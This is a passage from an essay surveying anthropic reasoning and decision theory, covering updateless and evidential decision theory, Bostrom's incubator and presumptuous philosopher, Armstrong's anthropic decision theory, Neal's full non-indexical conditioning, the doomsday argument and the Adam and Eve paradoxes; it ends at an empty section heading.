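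This reply is stronger than it may look, because the defender of the plan wants Ann to give weight to nine cases in which somebody else is the only decider, and she knows that none of them is real. DiGiovanni says he doesn't care about worlds that don't exist. But he must also accept that ten people who share a goal, have accurate beliefs and reason without mistakes will predictably raise less for their charity than ten who ignore what the organiser tells them.

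One reader of the essay objected that anyone who foresees that her future self will update has a reason to change herself now so that she won't. Most agents would then descend from ones who had made this change, and the reader thought it would be odd if nearly all of them reasoned incorrectly. DiGiovanni answered that their predecessors had committed them to not updating, whereas he was under no such commitment. The reader then suggested that if DiGiovanni's younger self had failed to resolve not to update only because he hadn't heard of the idea, he could correct the oversight by acting as if he had made that resolution. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct, since the plan would have been best from a point of view that isn't his.

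*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also appeals to commitment. It proposes that the reason to follow a policy comes from something like cooperation with one's past self, and not from decision theory. That fits the version with a meeting, where Ann has made an agreement with nine colleagues and would be breaking her word. It explains less well why ten strangers who have made no agreement should follow the policy.

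Some people would rather escape the problem by refusing to update. If Ann kept the probability of tails at 1/2, she could follow EDT and still say nay. DiGiovanni has an example that counts against this. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of ten people on heads, choosing that person at random, or on all ten on tails. Each person in a red jacket may take a bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose each of them cares only about her own money. Someone who doesn't update on her jacket values the bet at 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = $2 and accepts. But a person who plans to accept it whenever she gets a jacket has an expected result of

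1/2 × 1/10 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = −$0.25.

If she updates, her probability for heads falls to 1/11 and she refuses. So not updating gives the better result when the ten share a goal and the worse one when they don't. DiGiovanni thinks it is bizarre for beliefs about a coin to depend on whether people share a goal, and he seems right. The charity vote is better evidence against combining EDT with updating than against updating itself.

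### One question or two?

Perhaps the two answers don't conflict, because "yea" could be the best act for Ann now and "nay" the best rule for the ten. MacAskill suggests that a causal decision theorist can say both that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that the right sort of person to be is a cooperator. Daniel Herrmann apparently takes a similar view of EDT and UDT, and Wyeth's separation of theories of actions from theories of policies also suggests that both answers can stand.

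Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, rejects this settlement. He distinguishes a decision point from a decision problem. A decision point is an agent's beliefs, desires and available actions at one moment. A decision problem is a function that takes a whole decision procedure, runs it, and returns the outcome, including the resulting utility. It may run the procedure at several decision points.

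Demski argues for the distinction with a case called the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. People usually say that a follower of CDT should smoke if she enjoys it. But if she knows what CDT recommends, she can't believe that her own smoking is a sign of the lesion, because she would smoke with or without it. The beliefs in the story don't fit such an agent. We can't see this from a description of a single decision point, since the beliefs are coherent, but only by asking what would happen if the agent were really in that situation. Demski therefore wants decision problems to be *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities an agent uses should match those that result from running her procedure in the problem.

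The charity vote passes this test. Ann's decision point contains a probability of 0.9 for tails, and if the organiser runs the vote many times, the coin will have landed tails on nine of every ten occasions when Ann is a decider, so this probability is accurate. We can also have all ten people follow any procedure and see how much they raise. Ten people who update and follow EDT raise $550 on average, and ten who follow UDT raise $700. Demski says that if we judge procedures by their average results in a problem, the comparison no longer depends on which question we choose to ask.

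DiGiovanni, however, would not agree to judge Ann by an average that includes cases she knows to be false. Demski's argument shows that the two sides disagree about the same question, but it doesn't show a committed opponent why the average over all cases is the right standard for someone who has already ruled out one of them.

Demski also refuses to separate the decision points because he thinks of an agent as a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose. A theory that lets those decisions work against each other leaves out what makes them an agent. He doesn't condemn all updating, however. Someone may refuse to pay Omega because she wants good results in the real world and not in another one. On Demski's tentative account, learning how the coin landed then tells her something about what she values. The idea is odd, but it explains how a reasonable person might refuse. This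 justification is weaker for Ann, because she doesn't know how the coin landed and wants the charity to have the money whoever the deciders turn out to be.

He also concedes that UDT has a drawback. CDT and EDT need only the decision point (plus some causal information for CDT), so an agent can apply them using her current beliefs. To apply UDT, she also needs a prior, the beliefs by which she rates policies before observing anything, and the decision problem doesn't include one. The ten voters can use the odds of a fair coin, but it is hard to say what a person's prior is in real life, or how much mathematical knowledge it should include.

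Yudkowsky's rooms already raise this difficulty. If the prior gives the 256th binary digit of pi an even chance of being 1, the best policy is to say no in a green room. If the prior includes enough arithmetic to determine the digit, the best policy is to say yes if it is 1 and no if it is 0. The copies can't calculate the digit in their rooms, but it was never a matter of chance, and UDT doesn't specify whether to rate their policy using a prior that reflects their ignorance of it.

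## The incubator and the presumptuous philosopher: bets when chance decides how many people exist

The ten people in the charity vote exist however the coin lands, but in Nick Bostrom's incubator the number of people depends on the toss. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom describes a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world and makes one person or two, depending on the result.

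Suppose the incubator makes one woman, in room 1, if a coin lands heads, and two women with identical minds, in rooms 1 and 2, if it lands tails. The rooms look the same from inside, and every woman it makes knows how the incubator works. How confident should each woman be that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, if her reference class is everyone the machine makes, her credence in heads should be 1/2. Under SIA it should be 1/3, because tails puts two people in her situation and so gets double weight. If she then learns that she is in room 1, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA. Lewis and Elga, respectively, gave the same figures for Beauty once she knows it is Monday.

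Halfers can argue that Beauty assigned heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and that waking gave her no reason to change it. This argument does not apply to the woman in the incubator, because she has no earlier opinion about the coin.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence and Random Sampling* defends 1/2 differently, arguing that someone should update on being picked only if the picking was random. On heads the machine was always going to make this one woman. It did not choose her from a pair of immaterial souls, so she learns nothing from having been created. A supporter of SIA answers that on tails there are two of her, so she was twice as likely to exist.

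Suppose the machine instead has two designs, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, which differ only in a name tag. On tails it makes both, and on heads it picks one at random. A woman who reads "Snow White" on her tag knows that Snow White was certain to exist on tails but had only a 1 in 2 chance of existing on heads, so by Bayes' theorem heads has probability 1/3. She would have reached the same answer if the tag had said "Sleeping Beauty", so she should have said 1/3 before reading it. A defender of SSA can get back to 1/2 by adding that on tails she had only a 1 in 2 chance of being Snow White. But someone who relies on there being no random choice has to say that the answer drops from 1/2 to 1/3 once the machine chooses between name tags, which is hard to believe.

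### A decision without an anthropic probability

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets this dispute aside and looks directly for the right decision. Armstrong argues that the usual interpretations of probability don't settle which answer is correct. If the machine runs many times, half the runs are heads runs, but only a third of the people it makes are in them. Whether a person's credence is well calibrated therefore depends on whether we count runs or people. Bets don't settle the dispute either, because the price someone will pay depends on her decision theory as well as her credence, as Beauty's ticket showed. Armstrong adds that it also depends on how much she cares about her copies.

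Anthropic decision theory (ADT) therefore uses only what both sides accept: the probabilities an outsider would give (such as 1/2 for a fair coin), the agent's utility function, the fact that the copies are identical, and ordinary decision theory in non-anthropic situations. It then applies three principles to reach a decision.

1. *Anthropic diachronic consistency.* An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future copy will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences.

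2. *Irrelevant outside details.* If identical agents in two problems face identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they decide alike, however the problems came about.

3. *Irrelevant inside details.* If two situations have the same set-up, allow the same combinations of decisions and give each agent the same utility for every combination, and all the agents know this, they decide alike in both.

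Consistency is enough to settle Sleeping Beauty's decision, because she can commit herself on Sunday. The women in the incubator can't commit in advance, because they don't exist until the machine creates them. By the second principle, though, they should decide as they would if the machine had copied them from an earlier woman, and she would have committed them to the plan with the highest ex ante value. Armstrong defends this by imagining that Beauty also forgets everything before Monday. Someone then offers to sell her those memories back, just long enough for her to decide, and intuitively she has no reason to buy them.

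In an earlier version, the 2011 post *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, Armstrong assumed that an extra copy with the same knowledge and preferences would never give up anything of value to change the others' decisions. An equivalent axiom is that identical agents decide as if one agent controlled all their decisions. Armstrong concedes that some will find this too strong, since it assumes that adding or removing a copy makes no difference. The same objection seems to apply to the later principle. A woman may ask why she should follow a plan that nobody was ever in a position to make. The principle only states that her missing past is irrelevant, which is what she was questioning.

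Identical people know that they will choose alike. To cover people who differ, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we shall decide alike" or "we shall decide differently". A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. If the two isolated prisoners who think alike both believe that they will decide alike, both cooperate, and the linking comes true. If they both believe that they will decide differently, both defect, so that linking is not self-confirming.

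An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises her expected utility given that linking, using the outsider's probabilities. She never has to ask how likely she is to be in room 1. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory (UDT). The incubator shows the resemblance, because the women follow the plan that looked best before the coin fell, although none of them existed then.

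### What the ticket is worth

Suppose the machine offers everyone it makes a ticket that costs x pounds and pays £1 if two people exist. They will all give the same answer, so the question is which answer is best by the outsider's probabilities.

If the women want the greatest total gain, their calculation is the same as Beauty's on Sunday. The policy of buying is worth 1 − 3x/2, so they should pay up to 2/3. The same calculation applies to agents who care about no one's welfare and only want, for example, to make paperclips, because two profits buy twice as many paperclips as one.

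If they want the highest average gain per person, the second ticket on tails adds nothing, because two people who each gain 1 − x have an average gain of 1 − x. Buying is then worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and they should pay no more than 1/2. At a price of 60p, buying raises the expected total by 10p and lowers the expected average by 10p. The first group bets like a thirder who follows CDT and the second like a halfer who follows CDT, but both give the coin the same probability of 1/2.

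The averagers' price changes if they also care about other people. With n others, whom neither the coin nor the ticket affects, buying adds 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) to the average on tails and takes x/(1 + n) from it on heads. The highest acceptable price is then

2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n),

which is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.57 when n is 1, and close to 2/3 when n is large. Armstrong compares this with the trouble over reference classes in SSA. In this example the match is exact: if a woman includes those n others in her reference class, the formula also gives her SSA probability for tails. ADT thus gives the reference class a clear meaning, as the set of people whose average she wants to raise. It does not make the result less strange, since the price of a ticket still depends on strangers who have nothing to do with it.

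Armstrong uses the same ticket to show how linkings work when people differ. Suppose the women are devoted to a common cause, so their limit is 2/3, but each has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing a ticket at 5p extra because of its colour. Below 67p they all buy, and above 72p they all refuse, so at those prices they can safely assume that they will decide alike. At 70p, a woman who assumed this would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she did not. The assumption could therefore be false, so ADT agents cannot adopt it. Without it, each woman considers her own purchase alone, finds 70p too much, and refuses, so they all decide alike.

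When people's interests conflict more seriously, they need to agree on how to divide the gains from acting together. Armstrong leaves that problem open, so he presents the general form of ADT as a way to secure certain gains rather than as the one correct decision theory.

### Selfish people

Now suppose each woman wants money only for herself. The principle of consistency no longer helps, because the women's preferences conflict, with each wanting all the money to go to a different person. To find the best plan, each woman also has to say how much she values each outcome before it is settled who she is.

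Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness, using the machine that can make Sleeping Beauty, Snow White or both. A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about that one woman, so nothing matters to her if the machine makes only Snow White. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares about whoever exists on heads, since that person has her mind, but on tails she cares about herself and not the other woman. Their gains from a policy of buying are as follows.

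| World | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

For the physically selfish woman, buying is worth 1/2 − 3x/4, half what it is worth to someone who wants the greatest total. For the psychologically selfish woman, it is worth 1/2 − x, the same as for an averager. Armstrong then uses the principle of irrelevant inside details to carry over the decisions from the unselfish cases.

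Neither kind is quite what we usually mean by selfishness. The physically selfish woman gives weight to a world in which she was never born, even though she has been. Armstrong doubts that John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for society without knowing who they will be, can be extended to people who do not know whether they exist. The psychologically selfish woman counts another woman's loss as her own on heads but ignores another woman's gain on tails. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who could change their definition of it would want to.

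In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai suggests that humans may be selfish because they are not updateless. A newborn's brain cannot contain a description of its owner, so something else must explain how each person comes to care more about herself than about others. One proposed repair is to replace "me" with a particular individual and care about her welfare in every possible world, including those where someone else makes the decision. These values are consistent, and if the individual is Sleeping Beauty, they lead to the physically selfish price. But a woman who hasn't read her name tag doesn't know which individual should replace "me".

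She could work out the probability that two people exist and pay that much for her own chance of £1, as Beauty did when betting for chocolate. She would pay £2/3 under SIA and £1/2 under SSA. The two kinds of selfishness give the same two prices, so in the selfish case ADT restates the old disagreement without resolving it.

### A trillion times as many people

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is the incubator on the scale of the universe. Physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates that the evidence supports equally. On theory T1 the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on T2 a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. By SIA, the odds in favour of T2 are

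1 × 10³⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10¹²,

or a trillion to one. Even if they do the experiment and get a result that is a million times as likely on T1 as on T2, the philosopher still considers T2 a million times as probable. Neal points out that the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck in an experiment is surely greater than one in a trillion, so that virtually no result could change the philosopher's mind. Bostrom concludes that we should reject SIA. Under SSA, with all observers as the reference class, the odds stay even.

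Armstrong adds the condition that the number of people in the philosopher's situation has to grow with the population. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, the larger universe would make this philosopher's existence a trillion times as likely, but any given observer there would be a trillion times less likely to be the philosopher. The two effects would cancel.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* thinks the philosopher has a good record, since the known universe has kept getting bigger. Another replies that the Steady State theory lost to the Big Bang although it implied a larger universe. The first commenter's point, however, was about how big the universe finally turns out to be, not about every dispute between theories along the way. Such a record could justify some leaning towards large universes, but not ignoring an experiment.

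To apply ADT, suppose there is one such philosopher if T1 is true and a trillion if T2 is true, and that every one of them can buy a ticket that pays £1 on T2. With N for a trillion, the best policy for philosophers who want the greatest total gain is to pay up to

N / (N + 1),

which is about a trillionth of a pound short of the full prize. Averagers pay up to 1/2. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher also bets at even odds, because a winner collects only one prize. This is true of the psychologically selfish kind. By Armstrong's own earlier definitions, a physically selfish philosopher would pay as much as the philosophers who want the greatest total.

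ADT removes part of the oddity, because a philosopher can accept extreme odds without claiming to have worked out the size of the universe by reasoning alone. The philosophers bet on T2 because they win a trillion prizes if it is true and lose a single stake if it is false. Anyone who adds up gains should favour that bet even if the two theories are equally likely. But philosophers who want the greatest total will still act the same way and tell the physicists not to bother testing the theories.

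In Wei Dai's version, the experiment costs one dollar. If people skip it and assume T2, they will build a power plant that works if T2 is true, but blows up and kills someone if T1 is true. A UDT agent gives T1 and T2 equal weight and does not update on its own existence, but its decision procedure runs a trillion times as often if T2 is true. Skipping the experiment therefore saves about a trillion dollars for every death it causes. An agent who adds up the outcomes for all these people should skip it unless a life is worth more than that, while one who averages them should pay the dollar.

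Wei Dai compares the choice with an older puzzle of Yudkowsky's, which asks whether dust specks in enough people's eyes could be worse than one person being tortured. People have long disagreed about whether many tiny harms can outweigh one terrible harm, and the dispute has nothing to do with anthropic reasoning. Under ADT, the rest of the oddity in the choice comes from this question of how harms add up.

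### Belief or value?

Wei Dai writes that UDT in general "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". This can count in the theory's favor, since someone with firm views about populations can use them to settle her bets. But Wei Dai reports wavering between the view that we should give individuals less weight the more complex a description it takes to pick them out, and the view that the choice of a prior is more or less arbitrary. On either view, a question that looked factual now depends on something we can argue about indefinitely, which can count against the theory.

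One commenter would pay the dollar for the experiment and concludes that doing so implicitly rejects SIA. Paying doesn't establish this, because a person who rejects adding up harms would also pay. Another commenter thinks that linking belief to morality is a mistake, and that morality should rest on what we believe about the world.

A more basic objection to ADT is that people want to know what to expect even when they have nothing to bet on. A woman in the incubator may wonder whether she will find a second room when she opens her door. Under ADT, the price she should pay for a ticket depends on whether she cares about the total or the average, but two women with the same evidence should not expect to see different things because their values differ.

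Armstrong answers that our sense of what to expect evolved among creatures that nobody copied. That sense makes us care about who will hit the ground if we leap from a window, but our ancestors never had to work out which of two identical people they should expect to be. Perhaps that question has no answer. But the coin did land one way or the other, and the universe does contain some number of people. These facts do not depend on what "I" means, and it would be surprising if a woman could have no reasonable opinion about them.

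### Conditioning on a whole life

Neal's answer to the question about belief is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which takes as evidence only that someone with exactly one's memories exists.

Under Neal's approach, a subject must condition on everything she knows, because leaving out details can change the answer. Suppose an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with every number equally likely, and has each of them toss a coin three times in a separate room. One of them gets heads, tails, tails. If she conditions only on the fact that somebody recorded this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. But she also knows her own age, hair colour, school and taste in food. The chance that any given subject matches all this is tiny, so the chance that at least one does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The probability of 20 subjects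 is then 20/210, or about 0.095, and the probability of one subject is 1/210. SIA gives the same result by weighting each possibility by its number of subjects, but Neal gets it without a reference class.

In the incubator, suppose a woman in any given room has probability ε of having exactly these experiences, independently of what happens in the other room. Someone has them with probability ε on heads and 2ε − ε² on tails, so heads has probability

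ε / (3ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε).

If people's thoughts vary in the ordinary way, ε is tiny and the answer is about 1/3. If the women are perfect duplicates, ε is 1 and the answer is 1/2. If they differ only in one random detail with two equally likely forms, such as whether a fly has settled on the wall, the answer is 2/5. It is awkward that such a trivial detail changes the probability someone should assign to the coin's outcome, although Neal could fairly reply that real people are never perfect duplicates.

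Neal divides the presumptuous philosopher into two problems. In one, the theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how many inhabited planets it holds. For example, Marochnik's 1983 theory allows Earth-like planets only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, while a rival theory allows them everywhere. Suppose a tenth of the stars are at that distance and the two theories start out equally probable. Under FNC or SIA, our existence lowers the odds on Marochnik's theory to 1 to 10. If astronomers then find that the Sun is at the right distance, the odds return to even, because this is certain under Marochnik's theory and has a 1 in 10 chance under its rival. Under SSA, our existence doesn't change the odds, so the astronomers' finding makes Marochnik's theory ten times as probable as its rival.

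To test these answers, Neal imagines plasma beings who live in the atmosphere of every star, in small numbers that do not depend on which theory is true. Those in the Sun discover us. For them, a nearby inhabited planet is ordinary evidence against Marochnik's theory, because the Sun had only a 1 in 10 chance of being where that theory allows life. Once they learn that the Sun is in such a place, they return to even odds. Similarly, finding a fish in an acidic lake is not evidence about whether its species lives only in acidic lakes. The beings now know everything we know, so Neal thinks we should agree with them.

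Neal admits that the test isn't conclusive. If the beings use SSA and count themselves and us in one reference class, they will also agree with us, at ten to one for Marochnik. But to reach those odds, they must first favour the theory with fewer planet-dwellers just because it makes beings like themselves more typical, which resembles the doomsday argument. Readers who distrust that argument have a reason to accept some presumption about how densely life occurs.

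The other problem concerns the size of the universe. Suppose one theory implies that there are 10²⁴ galaxies and another 10¹², with life equally common in both. FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one, and the plasma beings don't change this, because the larger universe has more of them too. Neal declines to give a verdict because, he argues, we have no sound basis for prior opinions about the shape of the universe. Supporters of the smaller theory could cancel the odds by adding a trillion similar universes to it. This shows that the trillion-to-one ratio is weak evidence, but it hardly defends FNC, which still favours the theory that postulates the most galaxies.

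### Silent universes and infinite ones

SIA favours crowded universes, which should have consequences that astronomers can check. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that under SIA we should expect many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. The paper concludes that supporters of SIA need some process that suppresses observers, and counts this as tacit support for its own model, in which destructive "infections" suppress them. The argument assumes SIA, so it will not persuade readers who consider the presumptuous philosopher absurd.

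Neal's earlier calculation shows how such a process limits the crowding. Let p be the tiny chance that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. Whatever raises p, such as easier origins of life, also produces more species that might colonise the Earth before humans evolve or make themselves known to us. If the expected number of interfering species is kp, for some constant k, the chance that you exist with your present memories is roughly

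p × e^(−kp),

which is highest when kp = 1. FNC thus favours life up to the point where about one other species would have interfered, and our seeing none is then no great surprise.

Infinite universes are a more serious problem. *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* quotes the objection that under SIA, anyone who gives an infinite population any positive prior probability must end up certain of it, even though it is surely an open scientific question whether the universe is finite. If two rival theories both put infinitely many people in an observer's situation, she has no weights to compare. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* gives the example of someone who wonders whether she lives on a planet or is a Boltzmann brain. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many observers of each kind with exactly her experience.

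The method can fail even when every theory on the list has finitely many people. Suppose theory number n has prior probability 1/2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ people in her situation. Multiplying these gives each theory a weight of 1, and no constant can scale infinitely many equal weights so that they add up to 1. Armstrong notes that SIA breaks down in this way whenever the expected number of observers is infinite.

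FNC has a different problem, which arises in an infinite universe. If that universe has enough variety, someone with your exact memories is certain to exist whatever else is true, so conditioning on that fact changes nothing. Even a careful measurement stops being evidence, because somewhere an observer with the same memories got the same reading from a faulty instrument. Neal's interim advice is to ignore infinity. If each of a brain's hundred billion neurons stored a single bit, there would be about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories, while on generous assumptions the observable universe has room for 10⁴² observers. A universe could therefore be far larger than the observable one without containing a duplicate of anyone. This makes the advice workable, but it isn't evidence that the real universe is finite.

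Armstrong says that ADT has no special trouble with infinitely many observers as long as utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. Bounded utilities do help, but it is less clear that having finitely many options does. A woman who wants the greatest total may have infinitely many copies whether the coin lands heads or tails. Even if her only options are to buy or refuse, she then stands to gain an infinite amount on one result and lose an infinite amount on the other.

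### What our existence tells us about life elsewhere

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brendon Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Jesse Goodman try to keep Neal's use of all the evidence without the preference for crowds. They call their method full indexical conditioning (FIC). A reasoner named Alice conditions on two facts: that someone with her exact memories exists, and that a random draw from all observers would pick her. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being Alice, the probability of both is

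εM × 1/M = ε,

whatever M is, provided it is at least 1. The size of the population cancels, so the presumptuous philosopher's odds stay even.

The sampling step reintroduces the reference class, which Neal had avoided. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question, and that the apparent differences come from using population sizes instead of proportions. The incubator is a difficult case for them. Alice gives heads 1/2 if the class contains only the people the machine makes, but nearly 1/3 if it also contains billions of others who exist either way, even though both classes include everyone whose number is in doubt. Perhaps only the widest class is right, in which case FIC gives an attractive pair of answers, about 1/3 for an incubator in a populated world and even odds for the philosopher. But Alice's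 credence in heads then depends on distant strangers, just as the averager's ticket price did.

Brewer and colleagues apply FIC to three questions about life in the universe. The first is how common it is. Suppose there are N suitable sites, life arises at each with probability θ, and conscious observers then follow with probability φ. Alice's existence supports values of θ and φ in proportion to

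1 − (1 − θφ)^N,

the probability that anyone exists at all. This is close to 1 once θφ is well above 1/N, so Alice can rule out only values so low that the universe would probably be empty. Under FNC she would learn far more. If she began by treating every order of magnitude of θ and φ as equally likely, her existence alone would make her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand.

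Another question is whether life's early start on Earth, within about half a billion years of the planet's formation, shows that life begins easily. Let λ be the rate at which it begins on a habitable planet, per billion years, and let the planet stay habitable for ten billion years. Apart from a factor for the existence of any observers at all, the evidence supports each value of λ in proportion to

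λe^(−λ/2) / (1 − e^(−10λ)).

This peaks at about 0.74 when λ is close to 2, and it levels off at 0.1 as λ approaches zero. The best-supported rate is therefore only about seven times as well supported as a very low one, so someone who started out pessimistic can remain pessimistic.

The last question is why we orbit a star like the Sun when red dwarfs are far more common. If G and R are the numbers of observers around sunlike stars and red dwarfs, Alice's position supports hypotheses in proportion to G/(G + R). Her position is fifty times as likely if the two numbers are equal as if red dwarfs have 99 per cent of all observers. This counts against a universe in which red dwarfs have the great majority of observers, but not against one in which they have about half. G and R count individuals, so sunlike stars might have larger populations rather than more civilisations. We also can't infer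 much from the present date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, about when observers live around red dwarfs, unless we already expect life to keep a similar timetable around both kinds of star. Most of the observers around red dwarfs could still be in the future.

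## The doomsday argument and Adam and Eve: acts that change how many observers there will be

Under SSA, a woman in the incubator case who learns that she is in room 1 should raise her probability that nobody else exists from 1/2 to 2/3. The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies the same reasoning to the human race.

### The shift and the cancellation

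If we number everyone who will ever live in order of birth, someone alive today has a birth rank of about 100 billion, since roughly that many people have lived so far. Under the "early doom" hypothesis there will be 200 billion humans in all, and under "late doom" there will be 200 trillion. Suppose the ordinary evidence about asteroids, wars and so on leaves the two hypotheses equally probable.

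Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, a person should treat her rank as a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be. Her own rank then has a probability of 1 in 200 billion on early doom and 1 in 200 trillion on late doom. The odds of early to late doom become

(1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹¹)) : (1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹⁴)) = 1,000 : 1,

so early doom has a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. The exact rank makes no difference, provided that both hypotheses allow it. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, uses a rank of 60 billion and an optimist who starts by giving early doom only 5 per cent. She ends up at 98 per cent.

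Bostrom thinks a person's birth rank still counts as a random draw after she learns it, just as a ball from an urn does after we read its number. This is his reply to the objection that nothing about her is random because she already knows when she was born. He gives the example of a larger incubator, which fills one cell on tails and a hundred on heads. On his view, someone who finds that he is in cell 1 should raise the probability of tails from 1/2 to 100/101, even though he now knows exactly where he is.

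SIA cancels the shift exactly. Before she considers her rank, she should favour late doom by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many people. Her rank then favours early doom by 1,000 to 1, and the odds return to even. For a hypothesis with N people and prior probability 1/2, the weight is

1/2 × N × 1/N = 1/2,

whatever N is. We can also see this in one step: exactly one person has her rank on either hypothesis, so neither contains more people in her situation. The cancellation isn't free, since the factor N is also what made the philosopher so presumptuous.

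Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers a variant of the doomsday argument that starts from our importance instead of our birth rank. The present seems to be a crucial period in history, and it is unlikely in advance that we should be among the most important people who will ever exist, so perhaps humanity will not outlast this period. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original, but that we still do not have to accept its conclusion.

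### Eve and the serpent

In the doomsday argument, a person only forms an opinion about how many others there will be. In Bostrom's stories of Adam and Eve, the first two humans decide that number, or try to. They know that if Eve has a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants, who will cover the Earth with misery. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve conceived, they would be the first two of billions of people, which is an extraordinary position, whereas if she doesn't, they are the only two.

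Suppose that biology gives Eve a 1/2 chance of conceiving if she and Adam embrace, and that a child would bring the total population to two billion. A random member of that population is one of the first two with probability 2/(2 × 10⁹), or 10⁻⁹. Under SSA her probability of conceiving is therefore

(1/2 × 10⁻⁹) / (1/2 × 10⁻⁹ + 1/2 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹,

one in a billion. Under SIA it stays at 1/2. Bostrom adds that Eve may have any amount of medical evidence about how often couples like them conceive, and SSA still gives this answer.

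Suppose Eve assigns a value of 1 to the embrace and −100 to expulsion. If she follows EDT, she uses the probability of conceiving given that she embraces Adam. Under SSA, this probability is one in a billion, so she embraces him.

CDT protects Eve less than we might expect, because pregnancy would be an effect of her act. To evaluate embracing Adam, she needs the probability that she would conceive if she did. If she is sure that she will refrain, there will be two people whether or not she would have conceived, so her rank is no evidence about whether she would, and the probability is 1/2. Embracing him is then worth 1 − 50 = −49, and she refrains. If she is sure that she will embrace him, SSA reduces the probability to one in a billion, and she goes ahead. Both policies are ratifiable, although embracing has an ex ante value of −49 and refraining has an ex ante value of 0.

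### Lazy Adam

Next, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve now have a certain way of producing a child, and they firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. Under SSA its probability, given the resolve, is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.99999.

So Adam can rest and wait for the deer, which he seems able to summon by making a resolution. In a companion story, Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and Eve later decides she wants the top card to have been the queen of spades. They resolve to have a child unless it was, which seems to give her control over the past.

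The trick has a limit. If Adam resolves to rely on it for two mornings, the prospect of two billion people still makes him about 91 per cent confident that both deer will appear. For three mornings, his confidence falls to about 0.1 per cent, because three such deer in a row are less likely than being one of the first two people in two billion. Bostrom notes in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* that for ten mornings Adam would have to resolve to have about 10⁴⁰ descendants if any deer failed to appear.

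Let the deer be worth 1 and expulsion cost 1,000. EDT values the resolve at

0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.99,

against 0.0001 for doing nothing, so it recommends the resolve. CDT does not. Nothing Adam resolves has any influence on the deer, so whatever probability he gives it, the resolve only adds a risk of expulsion. But if he has already made the resolve, perhaps on a whim, CDT can't save him from his own beliefs. He is almost certain that the deer is coming, so he will see no point in going hunting, and he will stake a great deal against very little on its arrival.

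### A world government that threatens to grow

Humans might one day be able to carry out Bostrom's other scheme. In 2100 an all-powerful and perfectly stable world government, UN++, learns that several gamma ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, may damage human settlements. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by m.

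For a person who knows her birth rank, SSA divides the weight of each burst by m. The probability of any one burst falls from 0.9 to

(0.9/m) / (0.1 + 0.9/m) = 9 / (m + 9),

which is about 0.9 per cent when m is 1,000. If there are ten possible bursts, she should be about 91 per cent confident that none of them will happen. Astronomers would put the chance of that at one in ten billion.

Suppose a burst does 100 units of damage and the colonies cost 50. For a single burst, the expected loss under EDT is 90 without the plan and about 1.3 with it, so EDT recommends the plan. Under CDT, the plan prevents nothing and adds an expected loss of 50q, where q is the probability of the burst.

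Bostrom points out that some theories of causation might count a long enough series of matches between the government's list and the missing bursts as a causal connection. If so, officials who expect to adopt the plan have reason to think it would work, and those who expect to reject it have reason to think it would fail. CDT then implies that they should do whatever they already expect to do, as it did for Eve.

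### An indication is not a power

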